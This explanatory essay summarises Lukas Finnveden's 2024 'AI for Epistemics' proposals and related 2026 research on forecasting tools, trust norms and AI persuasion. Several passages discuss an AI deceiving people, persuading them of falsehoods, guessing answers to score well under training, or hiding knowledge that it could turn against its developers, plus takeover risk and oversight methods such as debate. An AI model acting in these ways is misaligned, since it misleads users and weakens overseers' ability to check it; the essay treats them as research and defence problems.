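# Lukas Finnveden's essay "What's Important in 'AI for Epistemics'?"

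## What is the essay about, and what does it recommend?

*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) is an essay by Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who works on the risks of advanced AI. It is about how AI could help society form accurate beliefs while very powerful AI is being developed, and which work towards that end is most worth doing. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published it on 23 August 2024. Finnveden posted it the next day on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two sites where people concerned about AI risk discuss ideas. He calls it his "personal take" and says how confident he is in many of his claims, several of which he holds with low confidence.

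At the time, Finnveden worked for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that funds AI safety research among other causes. His EA Forum profile that spring listed him as a research analyst there. By February 2026 he had the same title at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, as he stated on LessWrong. He is also a research affiliate of Forethought and, according to its biography of him, was earlier a research scholar at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He credits many of the essay's ideas to another researcher, Carl Shulman.

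In this community, "epistemics" means how we make sense of the world and figure out what is true, as Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar describe it in *AI for epistemics* (2026). Examples include a newspaper's fact-checking, a central bank's inflation forecast, and an argument between friends about vaccines. Finnveden's standard for good epistemics is that whoever makes society's important decisions, human or AI, should hold informed and unbiased beliefs that take in as much of the available evidence as is practical. "AI for epistemics" is work to make AI help people and institutions find out what is true and decide on that basis.

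Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, and Finnveden has in mind a system that could automate almost all economically relevant human tasks. In 2024 he focused on the possibility that such AI would arrive within ten years, which he found plausible, though he thinks the essay is also relevant if it takes longer. Such AI would do much of society's research and forecasting, and people would learn much of what they heard about the results through it. It would therefore greatly affect epistemics whether or not anyone had planned for it. Finnveden wants people to plan for this effect now, partly because he suspects that a bad start would be hard to correct later.

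### Two kinds of work, three goals

Finnveden divides the work into two kinds. The first is technical work to improve AI's epistemic capabilities, meaning its abilities to find, predict, explain and communicate what is true. He wants "differential progress", in which these abilities improve relative to AI's other abilities. A method that made a model better at everything would contribute little to this goal, because it would also speed up dangerous abilities. A method that helped a model judge policy proposals but did little to help it design pathogens would be closer to what he wants.

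Finnveden also includes measuring epistemic capabilities under this first heading. A good benchmark (a standard test on which developers compare their models) can prompt people to improve their scores for years, which raises the capabilities themselves. A high score is also easy to show to a sceptic.

In the second kind of work, Finnveden wants to help information found by AI spread and to get people to trust it as much as it deserves. People might ignore a sound forecast because an AI made it, or accept a bad one for the same reason. His examples are an independent organisation that evaluates how truthful popular AI systems are, and efforts to get countries to pass good laws about AI communication and avoid bad ones.

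Most of the essay is about the first kind. Finnveden says this is "just an artifact" of how the post came about, and he doesn't think the second kind matters less. He does find the technical projects somewhat more "shovel-ready", meaning that somebody could start on them now. His later writing supports this view of the second kind. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026), he and Cotton-Barratt expect that as AI takes over more of software development, the main difficulty will eventually shift from building useful epistemic tools to getting people to trust the right ones and making sure the tools are accurate where nobody can easily check.

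Between the projects and the distant aim of a well-informed society, Finnveden places three intermediate goals:

- Society adopts good norms and practices for AIs as producers of knowledge. He means AIs that do original research, the sort of work Wikipedia would not accept because nobody has published it elsewhere.
- Society adopts good norms and practices for AIs as communicators, so that an AI in conversation can spread true information easily and has a harder time talking people into falsehoods.
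- For any given level of general ability, AI has high epistemic capabilities, and people have good reason to trust them.

The norms in the first two goals, such as openness about how an AI reached a result, belong to the second kind of work. The third goal belongs mostly, but not entirely, to the first kind. If a laboratory built an excellent forecasting system but could not give outsiders grounds for believing it, it would have met only half of the third goal. People would still lack the evidence they need to decide whether to act on the forecasts.

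### How Finnveden picks technical projects

Finnveden thinks it is easy to make AI better at epistemic tasks in the short run, but he expects much of that work to be irrelevant after a couple of years. So he looks for projects that will stay relevant, or that are especially good at showing important people what AI can do, or ideally both.

A project can fail to last for two reasons. One is what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that methods that exploit more computation tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. For example, a developer in 2024 could improve a language model's forecasts by making it follow a fixed series of steps that human forecasters have found useful, such as first working out how often events of that type usually happen (the "base rate"). Finnveden doubts that the systems that matter later will contain such hard-coded steps. They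 will probably still use base rates, but flexibly, going back and forth between considerations as a person would. The developer's sequence of prompts would then be of little use.

Finnveden recommends using computation rather than human knowledge. In his conclusion, he says the method should complement computing power, gaining value as computing budgets grow, rather than substitute for it and lose value. His favourite examples turn large amounts of computation into large amounts of training data. Such projects get easier as computing power gets cheaper, and researchers can test prototypes in the meantime.

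Work on epistemics can also become irrelevant if somebody with more money does the same thing better. AI companies have enormous incentives to make models that learn from synthetic data (text that other models have written) and agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Finnveden expects both to improve epistemic capabilities significantly. He still advises people who care about epistemics not to work on them, since the companies will do so anyway. He recommends staying in close touch with the teams that do this work, so as to plan around the advances and perhaps use prototypes before release.

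These two conditions conflict more than Finnveden acknowledges, because companies with a lot of computation want to own methods that keep improving as computation is added. For example, training on synthetic data meets the first condition about as well as any method could, but he rejects it because it fails the second. He adds in a footnote that advancing it might do net harm by bringing transformative AI closer and leaving less time to prepare. Only a fairly narrow set of projects meets both conditions: those where computation helps a lot but companies have little commercial reason to pursue them.

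Finnveden thinks a project can also be worth doing as a demonstration, above all for the leading AI companies and governments. He expects them to have a big advantage in building epistemic tools when transformative AI first appears, because they will have access to the best models and algorithms. He also most wants their decisions to be well informed. If a working demonstration impresses them early, they may start to invest and prepare. It doesn't much matter if the method behind the demonstration is obsolete in two years, although he would still rather it lasted for years than for months. He is "somewhat" in favour of this route, "but only somewhat", because he isn't sure that a demonstration in one field would move people more than their general sense of how clever the models are.

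The project of using AI to generate forecasting questions meets the conditions. One AI system writes questions about, for example, what tomorrow's newspaper will report. Other systems forecast the answers, and others read the next day's paper to score the forecasts. Human expertise doesn't limit the supply, so a larger computing budget produces more questions, and developers can train models on them. The questions can also serve as a test, which gives the project value as a demonstration. Finnveden's main worry in 2024 was that the models of the day might not be quite good enough, and that a later generation would make the job much easier. The case is weakest on the condition about industry. Finnveden classes the project with the computation-heavy methods that the bitter lesson favors, but he doesn't separately argue that AI companies would leave it to others, and a plentiful supply of questions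 with checkable answers is attractive training data.

Finnveden judges projects by how much an extra person or grant would add. Making AI agents better in general fails this test because one more philanthropically minded team would change little about whether or when it happens. By his account, though, it might help epistemics more than many of the projects he recommends. A more capable agent could read more sources, run more analyses and stick with a hard question for longer. Reading his test as a ranking of what matters most to AI's epistemic abilities would therefore get the order badly wrong.

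Finnveden also limits his focus to "ambitious epistemic assistance", by which he means AI that does a large amount of intellectual work and could scale up to be extremely valuable. Examples include flexible help with policy analysis and help with threat modelling, which means thinking through how something could go wrong. A tool that finds and combines randomised trials of medical treatments would not qualify because, he argues, somebody could perfect it without speeding up society's wider strategic thinking very much.

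### The six projects

Six technical projects come out of this as the ones he is most excited about, in no particular order:

- Build benchmarks for AI forecasting, or for other ambitious epistemic assistance.
- Automate the writing of forecasting questions and the checking of their answers.
- Work out the logistics of past-casting, which means testing forecasting methods on past events with a forecaster that has seen nothing from after the forecast date.
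- Start efforts inside AI companies to provide forecasting or similar help to the people who work there.
- Advance scalable oversight (methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided) and two related lines of research on getting AI to share what it knows.
- Run experiments on which arguments, and which ways of interacting with AI, lead people towards the truth and which mislead them.

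Finnveden comes close to recommending help for governments. He would like it to happen eventually, but he suspects that working with them involves more friction and that it is better to improve the tools elsewhere first. He holds this view weakly and says he would be glad to see someone who knows governments better try it.

### The January 2024 list

Finnveden had written about the same topic less than eight months earlier, in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), which he released on 3 January. It is one of a series of lists of ways to prepare for transformative AI, other than the technical work of aligning AI with human intentions. His favourites there were quite different from those in the later essay. They were to create an organisation that starts using AI to investigate important questions, and to develop and advocate legislation against bad persuasion.

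His model for the organisation was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many people trust because it writes up its research thoroughly enough for others to check. He thought a company or non-profit could use the best available AI for literature reviews and modelling, do research of that quality on a much broader range of topics, and become the place people go for a reliable review of the evidence. He wasn't sure what legislation should look like, but suggested that lawmakers might start with content that political campaigns pay for and an AI generates in real time, as in a conversation with a voter. The law could require citations for every claim, or require the AI to take the same positions with different users. He thought it was plausibly a good thing if such rules made it hard to build an engaging campaign chatbot.

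Neither of the January favourites is among the six projects in the August essay. Under the essay's division, legislation belongs to the second kind of work, which Finnveden says he neglected only by accident. The investigating organisation fits both kinds, since it would use AI to produce findings but much of its value would lie in earning public trust. Both ideas appear in the essay in weaker form. It lists laws about AI speech under the norms for communicators, and a non-partisan government agency that uses AI to advise on policy, another January suggestion, under the norms for producers of knowledge.

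The technical half changed much less. In January Finnveden was already recommending scalable oversight, forecasting tests on events after a model's training data ends, and research into sorting training data by date. He was more explicit then that he felt significantly better about work that helps people draw out abilities a model already has than about work that gives it new ones, since a misaligned AI could use its hidden abilities against its developers. The August essay retains the concern, but two of its six projects, the benchmarks and the automated questions, could easily make models more capable.

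Finnveden does not say in the August essay that he has changed his mind about his January favourites, and his remark about how the essay came about suggests that he had not. It is safest to read the six projects as his choice among technical ones, and to assume that he still considers the new organisation and the persuasion laws to be options.

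## Why start early, and why advance some abilities before others?

Finnveden makes two claims to justify working on epistemics now. He thinks there are "very solid grounds" for believing that AI's influence on epistemics matters, but only "decent plausibility arguments" that what people do early will still make a difference later.

Finnveden bases the first claim on how he expects AI to differ from the human experts whose work it will take over. Copying software costs almost nothing, so people could delegate far more questions than they do now. If developers learn to train AIs that reliably seek the truth, people could also delegate with less fear of being deceived. Researchers can control what an AI has and hasn't seen, so they can run repeatable experiments on which ways of reasoning work. Finnveden also sees a risk that once AIs make every decision that matters for a group's power, its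 members could believe foolish things without losing anything as a result.

### Unforced errors

Finnveden thinks the stakes are so high mainly because of the risk of catastrophe. He thinks most of the risk that AI takes over from humans comes from "unforced errors". Hardly anyone powerful wants a takeover, but he thinks many powerful people underestimate the risk of one. If he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it (roughly, things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time), he would more than halve his own probability of takeover. He makes the same argument about human extinction, since nearly everyone powerful wants to avoid it and he strongly suspects that they could stop the few who don't.

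Good beliefs may not cause all of the halving, because a world whose leaders judge AI risk well is probably more careful and cooperative in other ways too. No one project could correct everybody's beliefs, either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of takeover is 20% if leaders judge the risk badly and 8% if they judge it well. Work that made good judgement one percentage point more likely would then cut the risk by 0.12 points. Given the stakes, that might still be well worth funding.

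Accurate beliefs also have to lead to good decisions, and in a footnote Finnveden describes a case where they might not. Rivals may race to build AI because they think losing would be terrible, with the gap between winning and losing about as large as the gap between losing and an AI takeover. If no important player underestimated the danger of takeover, he would expect such races only between countries, because a government that saw a significant chance of takeover would stop companies within its borders from racing. He is less sure how countries would stop racing each other, but he is "decently optimistic" that they would if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at, say, 20% or more.

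An example shows how much depends on the stakes. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state and an AI takeover is worth 0. If both states race, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of takeover is 20%. If only one races, it wins unless AI takes over, and the risk is 10%. If both stop, there is no risk of takeover, and each does as well on average as in an even race. The table gives the average result for one state, assuming it knows all these figures.

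| If losing is worth | Both race | It stops, the rival races | It races, the rival stops | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 45 | 90 | 75 |
| 95 | 78 | 85.5 | 90 | 97.5 |

When losing is worth 50, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race even though they know the risk and would prefer that neither did. If losing is worth 95, stopping is better for each state regardless of what the other does. So even at Finnveden's 20%, knowing the odds of takeover isn't always enough to prevent a race. The two states in the first row would need an agreement and a way to check that the other kept it. Finnveden's optimism therefore depends partly on diplomacy, though better AI advice might help with that too. In Forethought's January 2024 list, he suggested that AI could help develop treaties and monitoring systems. Better epistemics might also keep a state from overestimating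 how bad it would be to come second.

### Would early choices last?

Even if good epistemics would prevent disasters, starting now needs a further justification. Finnveden gives five reasons to think early choices could persist, and he classes all five as plausibility arguments.

Finnveden first argues that political and self-serving incentives already make society's beliefs worse than its technology and talent would allow, and that those incentives won't disappear just because AI improves. Carl Shulman raised a similar worry in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that runs a podcast. He didn't doubt that very good AI forecasting and science would be feasible, but he worried that society might suppress AI's potential to improve its understanding because some people would find the results uncomfortable. This is a good reason to expect trouble, but only a weak reason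 to hurry, since the incentives will still be there in ten years and people could fight them then.

The argument from feedback loops is more about timing. Finnveden thinks people often choose the truth when somebody presents the choice clearly enough. But people who start with poor judgement can't tell which methods lead towards the truth, so they don't adopt better ones and their judgement stays poor. And as long as the evidence looks unclear, someone who wants a claim to be true can go on believing it and still think of themselves as a truth-seeker. Good judgement also reinforces itself, because it helps people recognise and adopt better methods.

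Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI for epistemics: The good, the bad and the ugly* (Forethought, 2026). They cite the Scientific Revolution as a case of good epistemics leading to better epistemics, and cults that make members cut contact with sceptical relatives as a case of bad epistemics reinforcing itself. They accept that other forces correct errors and that these feedback loops won't continue forever, but still think it fairly likely that epistemics will become much better or much worse than ever before. The examples show that such loops exist, but they are weaker evidence that a whole society could get stuck in a bad one, because a cult's members live among outsiders who can see the problem and sometimes get people out.

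Finnveden calls his third argument the "veil of ignorance". People may be more willing to invest in a new method while they expect it to support what they already believe, and may oppose it if they first learn that it will contradict them. He notes that there are exceptions, since some people may distrust a new method from the outset because it resembles an older one that gave unwelcome answers. The argument applies only until people learn what answers a method gives, which makes it one of the better reasons to start early. It is probably too late for general chatbots and today's controversies, because anyone can ask a chatbot about immigration and see whether they like the answer. But nobody knows yet what a new forecasting system would conclude about a treaty that hasn't been drafted, so opposing parties could agree beforehand to give its conclusion some weight.

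The argument from early investment has the least support. Finnveden can easily imagine the leading AI companies working continuously to make their models strong forecasters and strategic analysts, and sharing those abilities with other institutions. He can also imagine them using their AI almost entirely for other things, such as technical research. He finds it suggestive that he can imagine both, but writes that this "might just be a fact of my own ignorance".

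Finnveden's last argument is about who gets access, and when. Even if the best epistemic AI improves at the same pace, how fast it spreads can determine whether the people making an important decision have its help. He thinks it would probably be great for access to spread quickly. If the abilities are powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that they can check one another. A ruling party that got them a year early could do a lot with that advantage. It is less clear whether the advantage would last, but in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt worry that whoever has the best tools could turn better information into money or political power and so stay ahead.

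In January, Finnveden had also given reputation as a reason to start early, though it is not among the five. Trust takes a long time to earn, so an institution that people ought to trust in several years may need to start building its record now. The first to fill a niche may also keep a semi-permanent advantage. This argument is easier to believe than the one from early investment, because it doesn't depend on guessing what AI companies will do.

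### Why not leave it to later AI?

Someone who accepts all this might still prefer to wait, because later AI will be more capable and could presumably build better epistemic tools than people can today, for less money. In January 2024, Finnveden called the general form of this objection one of the best arguments against working now on the other hard questions on his lists, such as how to treat digital minds or how countries could coordinate during very rapid AI progress.

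He replies in that list that good advice may come too late. It is unclear whether AI will be able to analyse these problems before or after it has the abilities that cause them. For instance, AI might be able to automate most AI research two years before it can give reliable advice on whether that is safe. People would then have to make the most important decisions without the advice they had been waiting for.

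This answers the objection only for certain kinds of work. If a project makes all of AI's abilities arrive a year sooner, the advice comes a year sooner, but so does the danger, and the two-year gap remains. To close the gap, a project has to speed up the advice more than the dangerous abilities. The case for starting early therefore depends heavily on whether projects can do that.

### Understanding versus building

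Finnveden mainly proposes advancing AI's ability to understand and predict the world relative to its ability to build new technologies. His central examples of understanding are forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. He counts coding, AI research, biological research and robotics as building. He suspects, but is "not confident", that it is good for understanding to be ahead. He fears that new technologies will cause accidents, especially an AI takeover, or that the wrong people will misuse them, especially for biological weapons. Better understanding could help prevent both. He also wants differential progress in two areas that have more to do with trust, asymmetric persuasion and aligned capabilities.

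Anyone hoping to advance understanding separately needs it to differ from building in some way that a developer can use. Finnveden sees four differences:

- Building usually gives better feedback from experience. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, but a government that has signed a treaty can't see what would have happened without it.
- In building, accurate and precise mathematical models are usually easier to make, and more useful. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, while nobody has a comparable equation for whether a coalition will hold.
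- Technology is usually more specialised and modular. Someone can improve a battery without knowing much about the rest of the car, but a judgement about a trade war may draw on economics, history and the personalities of a few officials.
- Understanding is more often political, so managing and correcting for political bias matters more.

Finnveden expects some methods to help mostly with tasks that depend on understanding. Scalable oversight is most useful where experience gives little feedback, so a coding team with good automatic tests needs it less. Developers can also practise directly on tasks that depend on understanding, for example by having models forecast events the models haven't seen and keeping the methods that do best.

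Finnveden says there are exceptions to all four differences. Weather forecasting, for example, is about understanding, but forecasters get daily feedback and have excellent mathematical models. Drug development counts as building, yet a company may wait years to learn whether a drug works. He claims only that the differences hold often enough for understanding and building to need somewhat different methods, which "may lead to some opportunities" to advance one of them.

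A LessWrong commenter has raised a further difficulty. Good research consists largely of working out what the problem is, what is already known and what follows from it. An AI that improved at this in general would be better at geopolitics, but also at choosing the next machine-learning experiment. The commenter doubts that the trade-off is one for one, which seems right, but the more general an improvement in reasoning is, the less it will favour understanding over machine-learning research.

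Finnveden applies this test to his own interests in at least one case. He would like a competent model that had seen nothing from the last hundred years or more, because researchers could use it to study what makes long-range forecasts succeed. There isn't enough old text for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so most of the data would have to be synthetic. He still advises against working on synthetic data, because that work would speed up AI as a whole, but he thinks it could be useful to study how to stop knowledge of the present from leaking into such data.

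### Is AI racing ahead where feedback is cheap?

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar's article argued that the wrong kind of differential progress is already happening. AI is speeding up fields where feedback is fast and easy to get, such as mathematics, coding and the manipulation of people. It helps much less with philosophy, long-term strategy and even with softer sciences like economics. The commenter can't give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field, ask it to think hard about whether the conclusions are reasonable, and trust the answer. They said this ability was improving imperceptibly, "if at all", while coding and mathematics were improving rapidly.

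Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, has the same concern. Forethought interviewed him about whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science. The 2026 essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* attributes to him the view that AI is even more skewed than humans towards short tasks with easily checked answers.

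One likely cause is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts many tasks and gets a reward whenever its answer passes an automatic check, such as a set of software tests or a comparison with the known solution to an equation. Developers have no such check for a philosophical argument.

The essay suggests that this training could even harm open-ended thinking. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can only raise a model's score. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. Those models are old now, and one pair proves little about the training method in general. The essay also says that the training makes models better at checking steps and holding a long argument together, skills that philosophers need too. It reports finding no test that compares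 versions of a model with different amounts of this training on philosophical work.

Giving models more computation while they work on a task may widen the gap. James Tillman, writing for Forethought in November 2026, describes models that keep improving when they spend far more computation on a task than they normally did in training. He thinks the benefits probably extend further in fields such as mathematics or cybersecurity, where a model can easily recognise small steps forward. They could spread to other fields as AI gets better at telling slightly better work from slightly worse.

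The evidence on the building side is now quite strong. METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively guesses that AI's own help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

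This supports the commenter's claim about speed and makes Finnveden's fear that the advice will come too late more pressing. But it can't show that philosophy or strategy is lagging, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Nobody can tell from METR's figures whether models' strategic judgement improved at half that rate or hardly at all. The commenter would probably reply that this is the problem, since abilities that developers can't measure are hard to train.

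Finnveden listed feedback first among his four differences in 2024, so the commenter's observation probably wouldn't have surprised him. But it shows that "understanding" is too broad a category for choosing projects. It includes forecasting, where most predictions can eventually be checked against events, and philosophy, which has almost no such feedback. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* suggests that forecasting may be the easiest of these abilities to unlock. A developer could make great progress on forecasting tomorrow's news without making any on philosophy. Of Finnveden's six projects, the ones on forecasting work best for questions whose answers will become known. For philosophy and long-term strategy, he has to rely mainly on scalable oversight and related research, and on learning which arguments lead people towards the truth.

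### What changes when AI builds the tools?

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt reconsider the case for early work now that AI does more and more of the development. They think the quality of the underlying models was the central constraint on epistemic tools in 2024, but much less of one by April 2026. They were fairly confident that people could already build a number of very useful tools but hadn't, which made development effort a bigger constraint than before.

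They expect that constraint to ease as well, once AI can turn a large computing budget into a large amount of research and engineering. Three other constraints would then matter more. The first is computing power, which developers would need to run AI researchers, carry out experiments and perhaps train specialised systems, so the best tools might come from whoever has the most money. The second is adoption, because a good tool achieves nothing if the right people don't trust it enough to use it. The third is the need for a way to check what is true. Coding agents are good partly because software gives clear signals about what works, but it is hard to tell whether a conceptual clarification really clarifies anything or only feels satisfying. Human judges can provide this feedback for a while, but they become disproportionately expensive as AI makes the rest of the work cheap.

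This partly supports the case for waiting. If a well-funded team will soon be able to produce a strong tool quickly, there is less reason to spend two years building one by hand. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt still don't want to wait until such tools are trivially cheap, because the order in which abilities arrive may matter a lot when everything moves fast. They also expect early tools to have lasting influence, since people tend to stay with what they already use. They would like AI companies, large philanthropists and governments to want these tools before it is possible to build them.

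Some of the work also takes human time, however good AI becomes. For example, a team that wants to automate a kind of research might record researchers discussing it with each other, which more AI labour won't necessarily speed up. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt also suggest designing training loops in which a model improves by working against itself. Models may be able to learn a lot from the right loop before they can come up with it themselves.

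The urgency of starting early depends on the tool. For forecasting, Finnveden expects few problems with checking answers and thinks investors are probably already interested, so he would put early effort into data, for example by training models only on text from before a certain date. He sees more urgency for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. That advantage shrinks as AI takes over the development, because anyone with money can buy computation. With automated conceptual research, he worries that people might adopt it too easily, before anyone has a good way to tell whether it helps.

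## How could people tell which AI advice deserves trust?

People mostly ask an AI about things they don't know, so they have trouble judging the answer itself. They can look at other evidence, such as how the AI reached its conclusion, how it did in independent tests and whether anyone paid to influence it. Finnveden proposes two sets of norms that would produce more of this evidence, one for AIs that do original research and one for AIs that talk to people.

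### Norms for research and for conversation

Finnveden asks in the Forethought essay for openness about how AIs arrive at their research results, and for as little formal or informal censorship of those results as possible. He also wants a government agency that uses AI to advise on policy and is non-partisan in practice as well as in name. His analogy is the US Congressional Budget Office, which dates from the 1970s and makes Congress less dependent on the executive branch's budget office, whose director the president appoints. In Forethought's January 2024 list, he argues that such an agency would reduce the government's reliance on AI companies' advisers and make the AI advice it receives less partisan. A more modest agency could just check that the AI other departments use is neutral and honest. Finnveden thinks the Congressional Budget Office has been fairly successful, though he admits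 he bases this on its Wikipedia page and a survey of economists.

Most people couldn't judge an AI's methods even if a company published them all. Finnveden therefore wants as many groups as possible to have a technically capable institution that they trust to judge for them. Institutions with different politics could all inspect one central project, or each could train its own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers agree. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because AIs trained on much the same text could share mistakes. Inspection is also difficult because companies want to keep trade secrets. Finnveden gives a partial solution in his January list. A company that trains a model to follow a short written constitution can publish the constitution without releasing all its data. Outsiders would still have to trust that the company used it, so he also suggests whistleblower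 policies and outside auditors.

For AIs that talk to people, he wants companies to publish the rules by which their models decide what to communicate. He would also like independent evaluators to report:

- what share of an AI's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false;
- how it does on lie-detection tests;
- how much it contradicts itself when talking to different audiences;
- whether it becomes more evasive, or changes its tone or sources, when a question touches on politics or its developer's business;
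- whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after talking to the AI about related ones.

The last of these may be the most valuable, because it could catch an AI that misleads people without saying anything false.

Finnveden thinks two laws might help. One would ban companies from paying to have someone else's AI favour them. Walmart couldn't pay OpenAI to make ChatGPT more positive about Walmart, but it could still use OpenAI's technology to run its own chatbot that praises its shops. The other would forbid an AI from systematically telling different audiences directly contradictory things. He is warier of laws against AI falsehoods. A ban on "blatant" falsehoods might be good if the threshold were high and the judging reasonable, but it could be very bad if it were used to push political agendas. The law on payments seems the safest of the three, because a court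 can establish that a company paid without ruling on what is true.

Parts of this exist in 2026. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and in October it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That may be true, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether a model used good judgement than whether it followed a rule. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on factual questions that they can't answer correctly. In its tests that autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. These results are useful but cover little of Finnveden's list. A model could score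 well and still tell different audiences contradictory things or leave people worse informed.

### Is AI more convincing when it is right?

People could trust AI more safely if it were much better at convincing them of true things than of false ones. Finnveden calls this asymmetric persuasion. Suppose an AI talks to people about whether a dam is safe. In this invented example, it convinces 70 out of 100 people when it argues for the true answer and 40 out of 100 when it argues for the false one. A second AI convinces 95 when it argues for the true answer and 90 when it argues for the false one. If each argues for the truth half the time, 64% of the people the first AI convinces have the right answer, compared with 51% for the second. The second AI is more persuasive, but being convinced by it is very weak evidence that its answer is right.

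Finnveden's evidence in 2024 came from "web of lies", a test in a set of evaluations by Google DeepMind. The models tested, which are now long out of date, seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. Finnveden wondered whether they were just bad at lying because developers had trained them to be honest. Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, told him that, as far as Shah knew, the team had had no trouble getting the model to lie.

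Newer results are less reassuring. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. In a pooled analysis of 677 conversations where an AI adviser disagreed with the person, the AI persuaded the person 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. This analysis was unplanned, and the planned tests gave weaker evidence that correct advice is more persuasive. The first experiment found no advantage for correct answers. In the last, AI advisers persuaded more people when they were right (78% against 63%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Human advisers were clearly more persuasive when they were right (65% against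 33%).

The advantage also depends on how sure people are to begin with. Jones and colleagues estimate it at about one percentage point for someone who is 50% confident in their answer and 17 points for someone 90% confident. So truth makes hardly any difference with people who are unsure, and they have the most reason to ask for advice.

The team labelled statements as false or as misleading, meaning technically true but likely to push someone towards the wrong answer. Two human coders agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. Finnveden's independent evaluators will therefore have trouble defending any figure they report for how often an AI misleads people.

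Political questions often have no agreed answer, but researchers can still check the factual claims an AI makes when it argues for one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from UK adults. Participants said how far they agreed with a position before and after a conversation in which an AI tried to persuade them. The researchers then used another AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

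The models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 27% more so than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. This instruction also made some of them less accurate. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that people are impressed by a large number of claims, and a model that makes more than 25 in one conversation gets more of them wrong. If so, a company could make its AI less truthful by making it more convincing, without anyone intending to deceive. Users also shouldn't take a large number of factual claims as a sign that the claims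 are right.

### Getting AI to share what it knows

Even an AI that never misleads anyone may know things that people can't get out of it. Finnveden gives the example of an AI trained to predict stock prices, which could develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world while its developer sees only the predicted prices. He uses the term "aligned capabilities" for the knowledge and skill that developers can use for their own goals, as opposed to what the AI could use for its own. A takeover becomes more likely if the AI can use much more knowledge and skill than its developers can, because it would have powers that they lack and might not know about.

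Finnveden thinks this gap would be a problem even if there were no risk of AI takeover. Developers can train an AI towards goals that are easy to measure, so it would apply its full abilities to those goals but not to others. For example, it's easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true.

Three related lines of research try to close the gap. Suppose the stock-predicting AI has detected that a company is faking its accounts, and the AI's developers want to find out about the fraud.

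In scalable oversight, people check an AI's work with help from AI, often the same system. They might ask it to break its case against the company into small steps and then spot-check some of them. Or they might have a second copy look for mistakes in the first one's argument, which is the idea behind AI debate. The developers reward answers that pass these checks, which lets them train the AI on work they couldn't have judged on their own.

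In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong AI model learns from a supervisor who knows less than it does. For example, the supervisor might label companies as honest or fraudulent and get some wrong. The model might copy those mistakes, or it might infer what the supervisor was trying to identify and become more accurate than the supervisor. Researchers can find out which happened by testing the model on companies they already know to be honest or fraudulent. If they understood when models outperform their supervisors, people would have a scientific reason to trust a strong model on questions that nobody can check.

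Eliciting latent knowledge is about a harder case, in which the developers can't reward honesty by checking it directly. They could ask the AI about companies that auditors have already examined, and reward it for correct answers. But an AI that says what it knows would earn the same reward as one that says what an auditor would conclude. Their answers differ only when the fraud is good enough to fool the auditors, and then the developers don't know which answer to reward. The aim is to find a method that still produces an AI that says what it knows.

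Finnveden expects all three to help with the problem of AI persuasion too, because people could be more sceptical of an AI's unsupported claims and still believe its well-supported ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports one of the better recent results for scalable oversight. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points over hearing the defence alone. The score rose mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Nearly all of the gain came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

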